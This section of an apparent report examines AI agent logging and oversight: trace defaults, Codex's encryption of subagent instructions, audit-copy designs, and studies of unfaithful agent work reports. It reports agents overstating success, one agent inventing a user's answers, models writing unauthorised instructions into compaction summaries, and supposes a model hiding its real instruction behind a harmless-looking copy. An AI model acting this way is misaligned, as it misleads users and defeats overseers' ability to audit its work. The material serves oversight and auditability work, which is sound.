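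The conventions cover authority and approvals much less well. The company TinyFish argues that they serve a developer looking for bugs. An agent ID identifies the software that ran, but no standard field shows who authorised it or whether a policy permitted a tool call. The April 2026 text supports this, since none of the eight operations it lists is an approval. Cloudflare's approval span helps, but a monitoring tool made for another product may not recognise it.

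Claude Code's tracing, which is still in beta, uses its own span names. A subagent's model and tool calls nest under the parent's tool call, so the delegation chain appears as one trace. A separate span covers the time spent waiting for permission. Claude Code also records each retry of a model request, according to Anthropic.

The common format isn't settled either. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository (*Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. The conventions still had the status "Development". Field names may therefore change, so a firm that keeps traces for a long time should note which version it used.

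### What traces leave out by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises developers not to capture instructions, messages or model outputs unless the user opts in. Tool arguments and results are optional too. Most of the products covered in this report follow that advice.

| Product | Contents in the exported record by default | How to change this |
| --- | --- | --- |
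| Claude Code | None, and the export itself is off | Turn on the export, then separate settings for prompts, tool details and tool content |
| VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant | No prompts or tool arguments | One setting, `captureContent` |
| Think, an agent framework on Cloudflare | No messages, tool arguments or tool results | `storeMessages` and `storeTools` |
| `wrapAISDK`, Cloudflare's wrapper for programs that call models directly | No messages, tool arguments or tool results | `storeMessages` and `storeTools` |
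| Flue, another framework on Cloudflare | Messages, instructions, tool arguments and tool results | Set `content` to false |

Cloudflare introduced agent traces in August 2026. Its *Agent traces for Think, Flue, and AI SDK instrumented by Agents SDK* advises developers to turn on content recording only when the contents are safe to store. OpenAI's published settings for Codex include a line that turns on prompt logging, which suggests that Codex doesn't log prompts by default.

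With contents off, a trace of the invoice run couldn't separate any of the five explanations for the mistake. With contents on, a reader could check all of them:

- The file that the bank subagent read would show whether the export was out of date, or whether the payment was there under the parent company's name.
- The mailbox subagent's search results, next to its final message, would show whether it dropped the email that said "paid this morning".
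- The delegation message would show whether the scheduled agent asked for the wrong thing.
- The two reports, next to the emails, would show whether the scheduled agent overlooked a line.

The session transcripts may contain the same evidence, so the defaults matter most to people who have only the trace, as an employer's security team often does.

Traces can be incomplete even with content recording turned on. Cloudflare warns that its traces are not a complete or lossless record of a conversation and that it may truncate long messages and results. Claude Code limits each piece of recorded content to 60 KB by default. It records a tool's output only if the call succeeds, and Anthropic lists cases where even a successful call's output isn't recorded, such as a file read that returns a PDF or an image. If the firm's bank export were a PDF, the trace could lack the most important evidence in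 the case even with every content setting on.

The export can also fail without anyone noticing. If the monitoring system is unreachable, Claude Code keeps working but drops the data, and by default it shows no error. If the program is killed, any unsent data is lost. A firm that relies on traces should check each morning that a trace has arrived.

### What 617 security findings show about logging

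There is little direct evidence on how many agent systems keep adequate records. Nian and colleagues measured this indirectly with Agent Audit, a scanner some of them had built that looks for risky patterns in program code without running it. An archived scan of six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) contained 617 security findings.

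The scanner classed 269 of the findings, or 44 percent, as critical. About 64 percent involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The paper argues that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit.

The scanner flagged many patterns as dangerous in well-known agent code, but the scan shows almost nothing about logging, because it didn't measure whether the projects record tool arguments, delegation messages or approvals. A tool can accept a dangerous command without checking it and still log it perfectly, and a well-secured tool might keep no log. A weakness that lets an attacker alter the log would matter, but the 617 findings don't show how often that is possible. The paper acknowledges that these are security measurements and calls them proxy evidence.

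The paper also calls the figure a conservative lower bound, which seems too generous. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, and automatic triage marked 615 of them (90.4 percent) as likely false positives. Most of those concerned privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate for the other six projects, and it could be very different. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Some of the projects are also research software, so they may not represent the products that firms use.

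A better test would run several agents on the same tasks, keep an independent count of their actions and compare it with their logs. The coverage and fidelity scores would then measure the paper's actual subject. Nian and colleagues have not yet measured all five of their dimensions on one deployed system.

### The case for recording less

There are good reasons not to store everything. OpenTelemetry mentions storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) adds that logs can leak API tokens, which work like passwords for software. It also warns that an attacker's text can distort a log and that an agent may reuse that text in a later session.

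Nian and colleagues argue that cost and privacy are reasons to design the record better. They suggest methods such as selective recording, redaction and encryption. Which of these preserve enough detail for an audit depends on the field, and they admit they haven't established which do.

The trigger, parent, model and retries take up little space and usually reveal little about anyone, so there is little reason to drop them. The outcome is also short, although a final report may name customers. The authority and approvals fields identify people by design. They can use internal IDs instead of names, as long as someone keeps the list that matches IDs to names, but nothing else in the record can replace the fields themselves.

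Delegation messages are worth keeping in full, even though they can contain private details, especially if an agent pastes in a customer's email. In the invoice case, the message is the only direct evidence of what the bank subagent was asked to do. Having agents refer to an invoice number where that is enough is a better way to reduce the privacy risk than recording only part of the message.

Which tool arguments to record depends on what the tool does. Search queries are short and can reveal gaps, such as the subagent never having searched for the parent company's name. For an email, the record needs the recipient and the text, but if the firm's sent mail already has both, the message ID may be enough.

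The strongest case for recording less concerns tool results. Reading the mailbox and the bank export could copy every customer's correspondence and every transaction into the log each night. Keeping only the rows that the agent matched to an invoice would reduce the copying, but in this case it could lose the evidence, because a payment under the parent company's name would be among the rows the agent failed to match.

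A safer compromise is to store the export once, in a restricted place, and log a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, because the contents can then have their own access controls. As of April 2026, it had not defined a common format for the references. A reference works only while the original exists, so if the bank's file is overwritten every night, the firm has to save a copy before the next run. A digital fingerprint could later confirm that a copy matches the original, but it couldn't recover a lost file.

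Passwords and access tokens should never be in the record, since no field in the minimum record needs them. Text from outsiders is harder to handle, because deleting a malicious email from the log would also delete the evidence of an attack. The harness can store outside text separately from its own entries and label its source. This matters more if another AI agent reviews the logs, as at OpenAI, since instructions hidden in the email could mislead the reviewer too.

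An operator could also save space by keeping full contents only for runs that change something, and a few basic fields for runs that find nothing to do. For a check that runs every half hour, this would remove most of the data. But a run that mistakenly does nothing can look the same as a run that had nothing to do. If the invoice agent had wrongly concluded that every customer had paid, it would have sent no emails, and the firm would have discarded the evidence it needed to explain the mistake.

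## Keeping the instructions between agents readable

A firm can keep a delegation message, the instructions one agent sends another, only if its own software receives the message in readable form. Since June 2026, with some models, the Codex program on the user's computer has received these instructions as encrypted text that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The program still records that a parent agent started a subagent.

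### How Codex's instructions became unreadable

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged pull request 26210 into Codex's public source code. The change applies to the three tools that agents use to instruct each other in Multi-Agent V2, the newer of Codex's two systems for running several agents. `spawn_agent` starts a subagent with a task, `send_message` sends it a message, and `followup_task` gives it more work. *Codex Is Still Open Source* gives the example of a log that once contained "Review the authentication changes and report regressions" and now has ciphertext in its place.

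Version 0.138.0 released the change to users on 8 June, according to Vaughan (2026), who runs a website about Codex. On 13 June Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of the payment company Zolvat, reported in Codex's public bug tracker that users had lost their readable record of subagents' tasks (issue 28058, *Regression*).

The older system, V1, still stored instructions as plain text, so people who wanted to read them could stay on it. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed this option for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in version 0.144.4 of 14 July, whose model list required V2 for both. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, stayed on V1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, GPT-5.5 also ignored the setting that turned encryption off for a while, but OpenAI has apparently moved that model back to readable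 messages.

Most of a subagent's work stayed readable. A user could still see the tools it called, the commands it ran, their output, the files it changed and the result it returned.

On 27 July the issue was still open. In an article of 25 July, Vaughan reported that an OpenAI contributor had declined the requested change because "the protocol remains under development", but two days later Vaughan wrote that there had been no official response. Perhaps Vaughan didn't count a contributor's comment as official. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mentions no readable copy in any version from 0.165.0 (27 October) to 0.170.0 (18 November). Some of those entries give no details, so OpenAI could have made a change without announcing it.

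### The path of one message

Suppose the invoice firm runs its nightly job on Codex with Sol. The scheduled agent's instruction to the bank subagent would take this path:

| Point in the path | Form of the instruction | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parent model writes it on OpenAI's servers | Plain text | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's servers encrypt it and send it to Codex on the firm's computer | Ciphertext | Nobody at the firm |
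| Codex saves it in the session history | Ciphertext in `encrypted_content`, with the `content` field left empty | Nobody at the firm, nor an auditor with a copy of the file |
| Codex sends the ciphertext back to OpenAI to start the subagent | Ciphertext | Nobody at the firm |
| OpenAI's servers decrypt it for the subagent's model | Plain text | OpenAI |

The instruction passes through the firm's computer because Codex keeps the session there, rather than on OpenAI's servers, and resends its history with each new turn, as OpenAI explained in January 2026. The firm therefore stores a complete copy of the instruction but has no key to decrypt it.

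More logging on the firm's side doesn't make the instructions readable. Vaughan describes a script that runs after every delegation and saves what the agent sent, but it captures only ciphertext. The script can still show how many subagents started and when, which might reveal an unexpected burst of activity. Codex's exported traces must also lack the readable instructions, whatever the settings, because the program never has the plain text to export.

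"OpenAI can read it" in the table means only that OpenAI's servers process the plain text. It doesn't mean that OpenAI keeps a readable copy or would decrypt an old message if a customer asked.

### A bad instruction and a good one badly followed

Suppose the missed payment was in the bank export under the name of the customer's parent company, with no invoice number. The scheduled agent might have sent the bank subagent either of these instructions:

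- "List payments that quote the number of an open invoice."
- "List every payment that could settle an open invoice, including payments from related companies."

A subagent that follows the narrow instruction perfectly will miss the payment. A subagent with the broad instruction will also miss it if it searches only for invoice numbers. In both cases, the readable record shows that the subagent started, opened the export, searched for invoice numbers and reported no payment from this customer. If the instruction was narrow, the owner needs to change how the scheduled agent words its requests. If it was broad, rewording it would probably achieve little, and the owner might need a better model or a second check.

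The owner could still test two of the other explanations, that the export was stale and that the scheduled agent overlooked a line, because the export and the subagents' reports stay readable. The owner could also see that the mailbox subagent found the email saying "paid this morning" and left it out of its report, but not whether the scheduled agent had asked it only for complaints.

The record may still contain hints about the instruction. A subagent's path might end in `match_invoice_numbers`, or its report might begin by restating the task. But a three-word name can't show whether the instruction mentioned related companies, and a subagent that misunderstood its task would probably restate it wrongly.

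In a July discussion on Hacker News, one commenter imagined investigating a worse accident, in which the transcript contains an unreadable message followed by a command that deletes a company's live database. The investigator would know what the subagent did, but not whether another agent had told it to.

### Messages in OpenAI's multi-agent interface

OpenAI also offers multi-agent work to developers who build their own applications, through a programming interface separate from the Codex program. On 22 November 2026 it was in beta, for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's guide lists three types of record that this interface adds to a response:

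| Record | What it is for | What a developer can read in OpenAI's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `multi_agent_call` | An agent's request to start, message or otherwise manage another agent | The action, the agent that made it and a short task name, but not the instruction |
| `multi_agent_call_output` | The result of that request | The new subagent's path |
| `agent_message` | A message from one agent to another | The sender and recipient, but not the message |

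A developer can therefore see which agent wrote to which without learning what any of them wrote. The `agent_message` in OpenAI's example goes from a subagent back to the main agent, so the encryption covers reports as well as instructions. However, OpenAI's sample programs print the text that subagents produce as they work, and a developer who saves that text can probably read the reports there.

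Choosing Luna kept instructions readable in Codex in July, but the guide makes no exception for Luna, so a developer using this interface shouldn't expect the same.

Instructions matter even more here because all the agents in a run share the same tools. If the invoice firm built its job on this interface and provided a tool for sending email, the subagent that reads the bank export could use that tool too. Its unreadable instructions might be the only thing keeping it from emailing customers. However, the developer's program carries out such tool calls, and each call identifies the agent that made it, so the program could refuse to send an email for the wrong agent.

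### Why OpenAI might encrypt the messages

OpenAI had not published a reason for the change when The Decoder reported it. Its November guide describes the encrypted messages but doesn't say why they are encrypted, so the reasons in circulation are other people's guesses.

The most common guess is protection against copying. A rival could train a weaker model on examples of a strong model dividing up work and writing clear instructions. The concern is plausible, since The Decoder reported that people suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of training its GLM-5.2 model on the output of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Commenters on Hacker News added that unofficial resellers, who pass customers' requests through their own servers, could collect the instructions. The protection is only partial, because a rival can still read the subagents' work and try to guess the instructions behind it.

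Another possible reason is privacy. OpenAI already encrypts some of a model's intermediate work so that customers' computers can hold it between requests and OpenAI's servers don't have to store it as plain text. According to PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, OpenAI avoided keeping data from earlier sessions because that would have conflicted with its privacy promises to business customers. The Decoder considers this explanation just as plausible as copying, but it only explains why OpenAI might not want to store the instructions, not why the customer can't have a readable copy. Before June, the instructions were already on the customer's computer in plain text.

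Vaughan suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions. Encrypting the instructions in transit wouldn't prevent this, because the subagent's model receives them as plain text and could still repeat them.

Encrypting messages between agents can have ordinary security benefits. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends it because a secure connection doesn't protect a message waiting in a queue. A signature also lets the receiving agent check who sent the message and whether anyone changed it. But encryption doesn't have to hide messages from the people responsible for the agents. The monitoring company TrueWatch encrypts the traffic to and from its agent, then decrypts it on a trusted server that keeps a readable history for users and audits.

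Of these reasons, only protection against copying requires hiding the text from the customer, so it is probably at least part of the explanation. This is an inference from the design, and OpenAI could have had a reason that outsiders haven't thought of.

The critics' case is easier to check. Pareekh Jain, an analyst Vaughan quotes, says that developers can no longer tell whether a failure came from a wrong instruction, poor coordination or the model's reasoning. The invoice example shows the same problem. A Hacker News commenter raised the issue of cost, since a customer who can't read the tasks given to 20 subagents can't easily tell whether they are doing useful work or repeating each other's. According to The Decoder, several developers reported that subagents sometimes failed to start properly because the system couldn't decrypt their instructions.

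Accountability also matters, especially for companies that must keep logs by law. OpenAI keeps detailed records of its own use of Codex to audit the agent's work, and its customers want the same kind of records for their own audits.

OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much a rival could learn from delegation messages, and the critics haven't published any showing how often a hidden instruction stopped someone from finding a fault. Still, every customer who uses Sol or Terra loses part of the record because a few might misuse it, which seems to put the burden on the wrong people.

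### Keeping a readable copy

Remizov proposed keeping the encrypted message for delivery and adding a readable copy for the user. In Vaughan's description, a setting would offer three modes:

| Mode | What the subagent receives | What the user's computer stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `encrypted` | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| `encrypted_with_audit` | Ciphertext | Ciphertext and a readable copy |
| `plaintext` | Plain text | Plain text |

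The readable copy would go into a field called `task_message`, which Codex would save in the session history and show on screen. Remizov also published a modified version of Codex that does this for all three delegation tools. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) cites this version as a demonstration that a user can have readable text while the subagent still receives only ciphertext.

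Nothing guarantees that the instruction delivered matches the one recorded. OpenAI's servers encrypt the instruction before it reaches Codex, and Remizov's version changes only the program on the user's computer, which can't decrypt the instruction to make a copy. So the parent model apparently has to write the task twice, once for delivery and once for the record.

Most differences between the copy and the delivered instruction would probably be unintentional results of shortening, but even these could mislead the invoice firm. The copy might read "Check the bank export for payments from these customers", while the delivered instruction was to count only payments that quoted an invoice number. The owner would then blame the subagent for a mistake in the instruction, and with more confidence than if the field had been empty. A model could also deliberately write a harmless-looking copy to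 hide the real instruction.

A better design would have OpenAI's servers make the copy, because only they have the delivered text. It could work like this:

1. Before encrypting the instruction, the server calculates its digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone changed the text.
2. The server signs the fingerprint along with the names of the sender and recipient, and sends it to Codex with the ciphertext and the readable copy.
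3. When the subagent starts, the server decrypts the instruction and checks that the fingerprint still matches.
4. Anyone who later wants to check the copy calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the signed one.

Other software already uses parts of this design. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a command that checks the signature on each message's receipt and confirms that the message's fingerprint appears in the task's journal. For Codex, OpenAI would have to issue the receipts. The firm would still have to trust OpenAI to sign the text it delivered, but would no longer depend on the parent model to copy its own instruction accurately.

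Remizov's proposal limits the copy to 8 KiB, roughly 1,300 words of English. That is enough for most instructions, but a parent that pasted part of a bank export into its message could exceed it, so the history should show when Codex has cut a copy short. The copy might also leave out some of what the subagent received, because OpenAI's programming interface lets the parent pass on some or all of its earlier conversation. A reader would then need the parent's transcript too.

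Vaughan argues that a readable copy would restore the audit trail and preserve whatever protection OpenAI wants. That holds if OpenAI mainly wants to protect messages in transit between agents. If it wants to prevent copying, the proposal would undo the protection, because a rival with an account could collect the readable copies. OpenAI could limit copies to verified business customers or provide them only for runs under investigation. Both options would be less convenient than the old logs but much better than an empty field.

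### What a firm can do in the meantime

A firm that needs to read its agents' instructions has several options:

- It can use Luna in Codex, where instructions were still readable in July. Vaughan warns that Luna is weaker at complex reasoning and with long texts.
- It can tell the parent agent to write each task to a file before delegating it. Vaughan suggests this but admits that the model may not always comply, and the file may not match the message.
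- It can run Remizov's modified version of Codex, which someone would have to keep up to date and which has the same matching problem.
- It can start subagents through a tool of its own, as a Hacker News commenter suggested. The firm's program then has to read the instruction in order to pass it on, so it can log exactly the text it sends.
- It can do without subagents. Codex's release notes from November name a setting, `agents.enabled`, for turning them off. According to *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, some developers have simply stopped using subagents while they wait for a fix.

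The firm's own tool is probably the best choice for a job as small as the invoice run, which needs only two subagents. Luna would also keep their instructions readable, but with its own tool the firm can log exactly what it sends without using a weaker model. A large coding project might start dozens of subagents and rely on OpenAI's system to coordinate them, and that system would be much harder to replace.

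### Hidden reasoning and compaction summaries

Codex was already hiding other text before June. A model's written reasoning reaches the user's computer encrypted, a practice OpenAI documented in May 2025, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source*. Some products show a summary of the reasoning instead, but OpenAI's multi-agent interface doesn't support these summaries.

Codex also receives compaction summaries from OpenAI's servers as encrypted blocks, which it sends back with later requests. The original messages and tool results mostly remain in the local log, so the user can still see what happened before the compaction, but not which parts of it were still available to the model afterwards. If the invoice agent compacted its session after reading that two companies had the same owner, the log would contain that fact even if the summary had dropped it. OpenAI's multi-agent interface automatically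 compacts the main agent and each subagent separately, so one run could contain several encrypted summaries.

A summary can also add something new. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published reports that during training some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into their compaction summaries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*).

Some people see no difference between hiding these texts and hiding delegation messages. One Hacker News commenter compared Codex's encrypted instructions to the encrypted reasoning in Claude Code's session files, and another thought OpenAI was starting to treat subagents as part of a model's reasoning. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that the two are different, because reasoning helps one model reach an answer while a delegation message gives another agent a task.

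There is a strong case for keeping delegation messages readable. Codex lets users read the arguments of its other tool calls, such as the exact command it runs on their computer. Starting a subagent is also a tool call, and it can lead to many more actions than a single command. The instruction also tells the subagent what to do, as the user's message does in the main conversation. If the owner had typed "only count payments that quote an invoice number", that sentence would be in the log, and it should also be there when an agent writes it.

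Compaction summaries are more like delegation messages than reasoning. A summary goes to the same agent, but after compaction the agent works from it instead of the original messages and may follow any instructions in it. Someone checking a long run needs to know what the agent took its task to be after compaction, and the original messages can't show that. Reasoning also affects later actions, but a reader can usually establish what happened from the instructions, tool calls and results.

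## Choosing what the user is told

Even if the invoice firm kept every record in readable form, the owner would see only "Three reminders sent" in the morning. Owners have no reason to open a transcript until something looks wrong, so what the product shows by default largely determines how soon they notice a mistake.

### From silence to the full transcript

Products range from telling the user almost nothing to telling them almost everything.

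| Level of disclosure | What the owner would see after the invoice run |
| --- | --- |
| Silence unless something needs attention | Nothing, if the agent judged the night routine |
| One-line result | "Three reminders sent" |
| Summary with links to the record | Who got a reminder and why, with links to the emails and sessions |
| Live list of running agents | A row for the invoice job, first as working and then as completed |
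| Full transcript | Every message, tool call and result in one session |

OpenClaw's scheduled checks can be almost silent. In one example, OpenClaw instructs the agent to report only changes that need attention and otherwise to reply `NO_REPLY`, so the agent decides what needs attention. If it has wrongly concluded that a customer owes money, it will probably also treat the payment reminder as routine and not tell the owner. Execution errors are less of a problem, because OpenClaw still records them as failures.

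A final answer can also hide several agents' work. OpenAI's sample code for reviewing a code change requests three agents to look for errors, security problems and missing tests. The program returns only the text that the root agent, the one in charge, marks as its final answer. A subagent's warning reaches the user only if the root agent repeats it. A longer sample also shows the user only the root agent's text, but sends the subagents' text to a log.

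The Go version of the short sample returns an error if the run didn't complete. The Python and TypeScript versions don't check, so a run that stopped before its final answer would give the user an empty reply.

Claude Code instructs its background sessions to finish with a report of what they did and where the work is, such as a file path or a pull request (a proposed code change). Its agent view also links to any pull request and colors the link by the request's current status. The color is better evidence than the agent's sentence beside it because it comes from the service that hosts the code.

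Agent view is a live list whose rows give limited detail. According to Anthropic, a small model writes the one-line summary in each row. Pressing the space bar opens a preview with the session's latest output, its result or the question it is waiting on, but not the transcript. Subagents don't get rows, so the invoice run would appear as one line even though it used three sessions. The "Completed" group also contains failed and stopped sessions, so the user has to look at the icon to tell them apart.

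### Why an agent's summary is weak evidence

An agent's mistakes usually carry over into its summary. If the invoice agent overlooked a line about a payment, it will report three appropriate reminders even if it has been told to be honest, because it still treats all three customers as owing money.

With subagents, each agent also shortens what it passes on, and a small model may shorten the result again to fit a row in a list. Any of these steps could leave out the email saying "paid this morning".

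The summary may mislead other agents as well as the owner. If the next day's invoice agent reads that all the reminders went to customers with unpaid bills, it may not check again.

### How often reports misstate the work

The best direct measurement comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers had chosen to log. They took at most one report from each session and had 435 after removing unsuitable ones. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the result. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not establish it.

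By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

In a separate set of 339 disputed claims that the agent had admitted or corrected after a user objected, 69 percent overstated the success of the task. The work behind them was often real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. "Three reminders sent" is a similar case, because the emails went out but one shouldn't have.

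Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a much lower figure for the same collection, reporting severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. The rate was 0.1 percent in 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Overselling counted as severe if the false impression of success was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every "severe" verdict.

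The two results are compatible, because most of the misstatements in the 37 percent would probably not meet Transluce's threshold. Miscounting a to-do list, for example, counts as unfaithful but isn't severe. The higher figure is more relevant to an owner deciding whether to trust a routine report, while the lower one better indicates how often an agent seriously misleads someone.

One of Transluce's severe cases shows that an agent's account of an approval can be false. An agent used a tool to ask the user sixteen questions, and the tool returned an empty answer each time. The agent invented the user's choices, saved them in a file for other agents to follow and presented a summary of the "decisions". The user noticed only because they couldn't remember answering any questions.

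Newer models may report more honestly. Anthropic tests this by giving a model a finished coding transcript with failures that a user would probably miss, then asking it to summarize the work. Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model).

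If those figures are right, the improvement is large. SWE-chat first appeared in April 2026 and includes fifteen model versions, so the 37 percent probably overstates the problem for the best current models. But the test measures whether a model reports failures already in a transcript, and a model can pass it and still describe its own work incorrectly. All these measurements also come from coding, where tests and error messages make false claims easier to catch. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents misreport office work such as sending invoices.

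### What reports leave out

A report can be accurate and still omit what the user needed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with tool records in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions and found that a report mentioned, on average, 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report that listed every search and file read would be no easier to use than the transcript.

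When agents in the study departed from their plans, their reports tended to describe a sequence of work closer to the plan than to what they did. For example, an invoice agent that planned to check the mailbox but didn't might write as if it had. The researchers measured only broad types of action and couldn't show why this happened. They also used an automatic check on whether individual claims were true, but drew no conclusions from it because it agreed poorly with human judgement.

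*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader could learn from different views of the same work. An agent running the model HY4-preview worked on 37 coding tasks, and the researchers generated 4,799 questions about the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A model then answered the questions using one view at a time.

| What the reader had | Questions answered correctly |
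| --- | --- |
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The gap persisted even when the work succeeded. For 30 successful repairs, readers of the reports scored 57 percent and readers of the full record scored 92 percent. In one task the agent had found that, for certain user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but it never conveyed this in its progress reports.

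The most common problem was that reports mentioned something without enough detail to be useful. Adding another brief mention of the missing fact made no measurable difference, while adding the evidence raised scores by about 19 points. For example, "the bank export ends at 15:00 yesterday" gives the invoice owner a fact they can use, while "bank export checked" only mentions the export.

The readers in this study were models, and questions built from the full record favor a reader who has it. The tasks weren't a random sample either. But the gap was still about 36 points on questions that two models both rated relevant to supervision. In a separate measurement, DeepSeek wrote, answered and graded the questions, and the gap was 40 points, almost the same as the original.

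Agents could usually supply the missing facts if someone asked. In the same study, the agent answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly when the researchers asked a copy of its session. An owner can do something similar by opening the session and asking, "Which payments did you fail to match?" But they would only think to ask if they already suspected a problem.

### What the Singapore Consensus asks of developers

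If users can't rely on a summary, they need a practical way to inspect the work it describes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends this for agents. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions and decisions, both during and after a run.

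The principle makes agent developers responsible for building logs that cover inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and interfaces that let end users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. Logs that only an operator can read would meet only the first requirement. The report cites OpenAI's idea of an action ledger, a list the user can check afterwards without approving each step.

In April, one user searched through folders and found OpenClaw's session files, which contained the evidence, but most people would find such files impractical to use. Agent view is more practical because a user can open a full session from its row, though they can't open a subagent's session this way.

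A separate principle, legibility, concerns what users see without looking for it. Organisations that deploy agents should choose which consequential decisions the product flags to users as they occur, and how serious a decision has to be before it is flagged. This matters more for the invoice owner, who had no reason to inspect anything until the customer complained.

The Consensus isn't binding and describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. The auditability principle doesn't specify what an interface has to show, so a company could claim to follow it by offering either a searchable list of every email an agent sent or a page of raw tool calls.

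### Why more notices may not help

Telling users more to make up for thin reports may lead them to stop reading. A check that runs every half hour runs 48 times a day, and if every run posts a message, even if it only says "nothing new", users can easily miss the one about a missing payment. Repeated alerts have the same effect. When OpenClaw turned its periodic checks into ordinary scheduled jobs, it removed the checks' special filter for duplicates and warned that users could now receive repeated updates.

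There is some evidence from studies of people overseeing agents, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize:

- Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three user studies and found that people had trouble checking an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. A better interface for finding errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.
- Catalan and colleagues watched four software engineers work with an agent. The engineers paid less attention as the task went on and overlooked details of what it had produced.
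- Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seventeen developers, who described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

None of these studies measured how many notices people can receive before they start ignoring them, and two were small. But they suggest that showing people more of the record won't reliably help them find mistakes and may make them overconfident.

According to Bengio and colleagues, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts, as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argues that agents should send only uncertain or higher-impact actions to a person.

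Very few actions seem to need a notice. In the SWE-chat sessions, 1,148 of 355,942 tool calls (0.3 percent) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. That is about one for every five sessions. The pattern covered only coding commands and would have missed emails and payments, so an office agent would probably take more actions that need a notice. But in the invoice run, the agent took perhaps 20 actions, of which three changed something outside the firm, and all three fit in one message.

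A product can also spare the reader by checking the report automatically. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim with the record. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60 percent when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. A product could use such a detector to decide which reports a person should read, but the detector would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight.

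### Six events that should always reach the conversation

The best compromise is a short list of events that always produce a notice in the main conversation, with everything else one click away. The harness should write these notices from its own record of tool calls. An agent may fail to mention an email it sent, or treat it as unimportant, but the record will include the call to the mail server. One notice per run is enough unless something is urgent.

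**Messages sent to other people.** The user needs to know about these because the recipient may act on them immediately, and the user will have to answer for them. A customer who receives a wrong reminder knows about the mistake before the user does. The notice should name each recipient and link to the text, because a count of messages sent doesn't help the user spot a wrong one. Messages to the user don't need a separate notice, but they should appear in the chat even if they also go to a phone.

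**Deletions.** Users need prompt notice of deletions. They can often recover a deleted file, but only while a backup exists, so finding out late may be as bad as never finding out. Temporary files that the agent created in the same run can be left out, because otherwise routine cleanup would produce most of the notices.

**Payments.** A wrong payment is much easier to stop or recover if someone contacts the bank quickly. A payment notice should include the amount and recipient even when the payment was within the agent's spending limit, since a correct amount can go to the wrong account.

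**Failures.** If a product is silent whenever there is nothing to report, the user can't tell a failed job from one that found nothing. Claude Code only partly solves this. While agent view is open, it notifies the user when an ordinary background session fails, but scheduled sessions trigger a notification only when they need input. A nightly job could fail for a week before its owner looked at the list of sessions. A failure notice should also list anything the agent did before it failed, so that nobody reruns the job and sends the same emails twice.

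**Denied permissions.** The user may need to act on a refusal, because it can mean that part of the work is missing, that the permissions are wrong or that the agent tried something it shouldn't have. An agent may also find another way to do what it was refused, and a report that mentions only the final success would hide that. If the same request is refused twenty times, one notice with a count is enough.

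The user should be told when a job's model changes, because the new model may do the job worse, cost more or, if it belongs to a different company, send the firm's emails to a business the owner never chose. The user doesn't always decide on the change. One OpenClaw user's agent switched to another company's model after using up a quota, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a safeguard that triggers a fallback to an Opus model. OpenClaw's migration tool has a good format for the notice. If it has to drop a job's chosen model, it names the agent, the job, the dropped model and the default.

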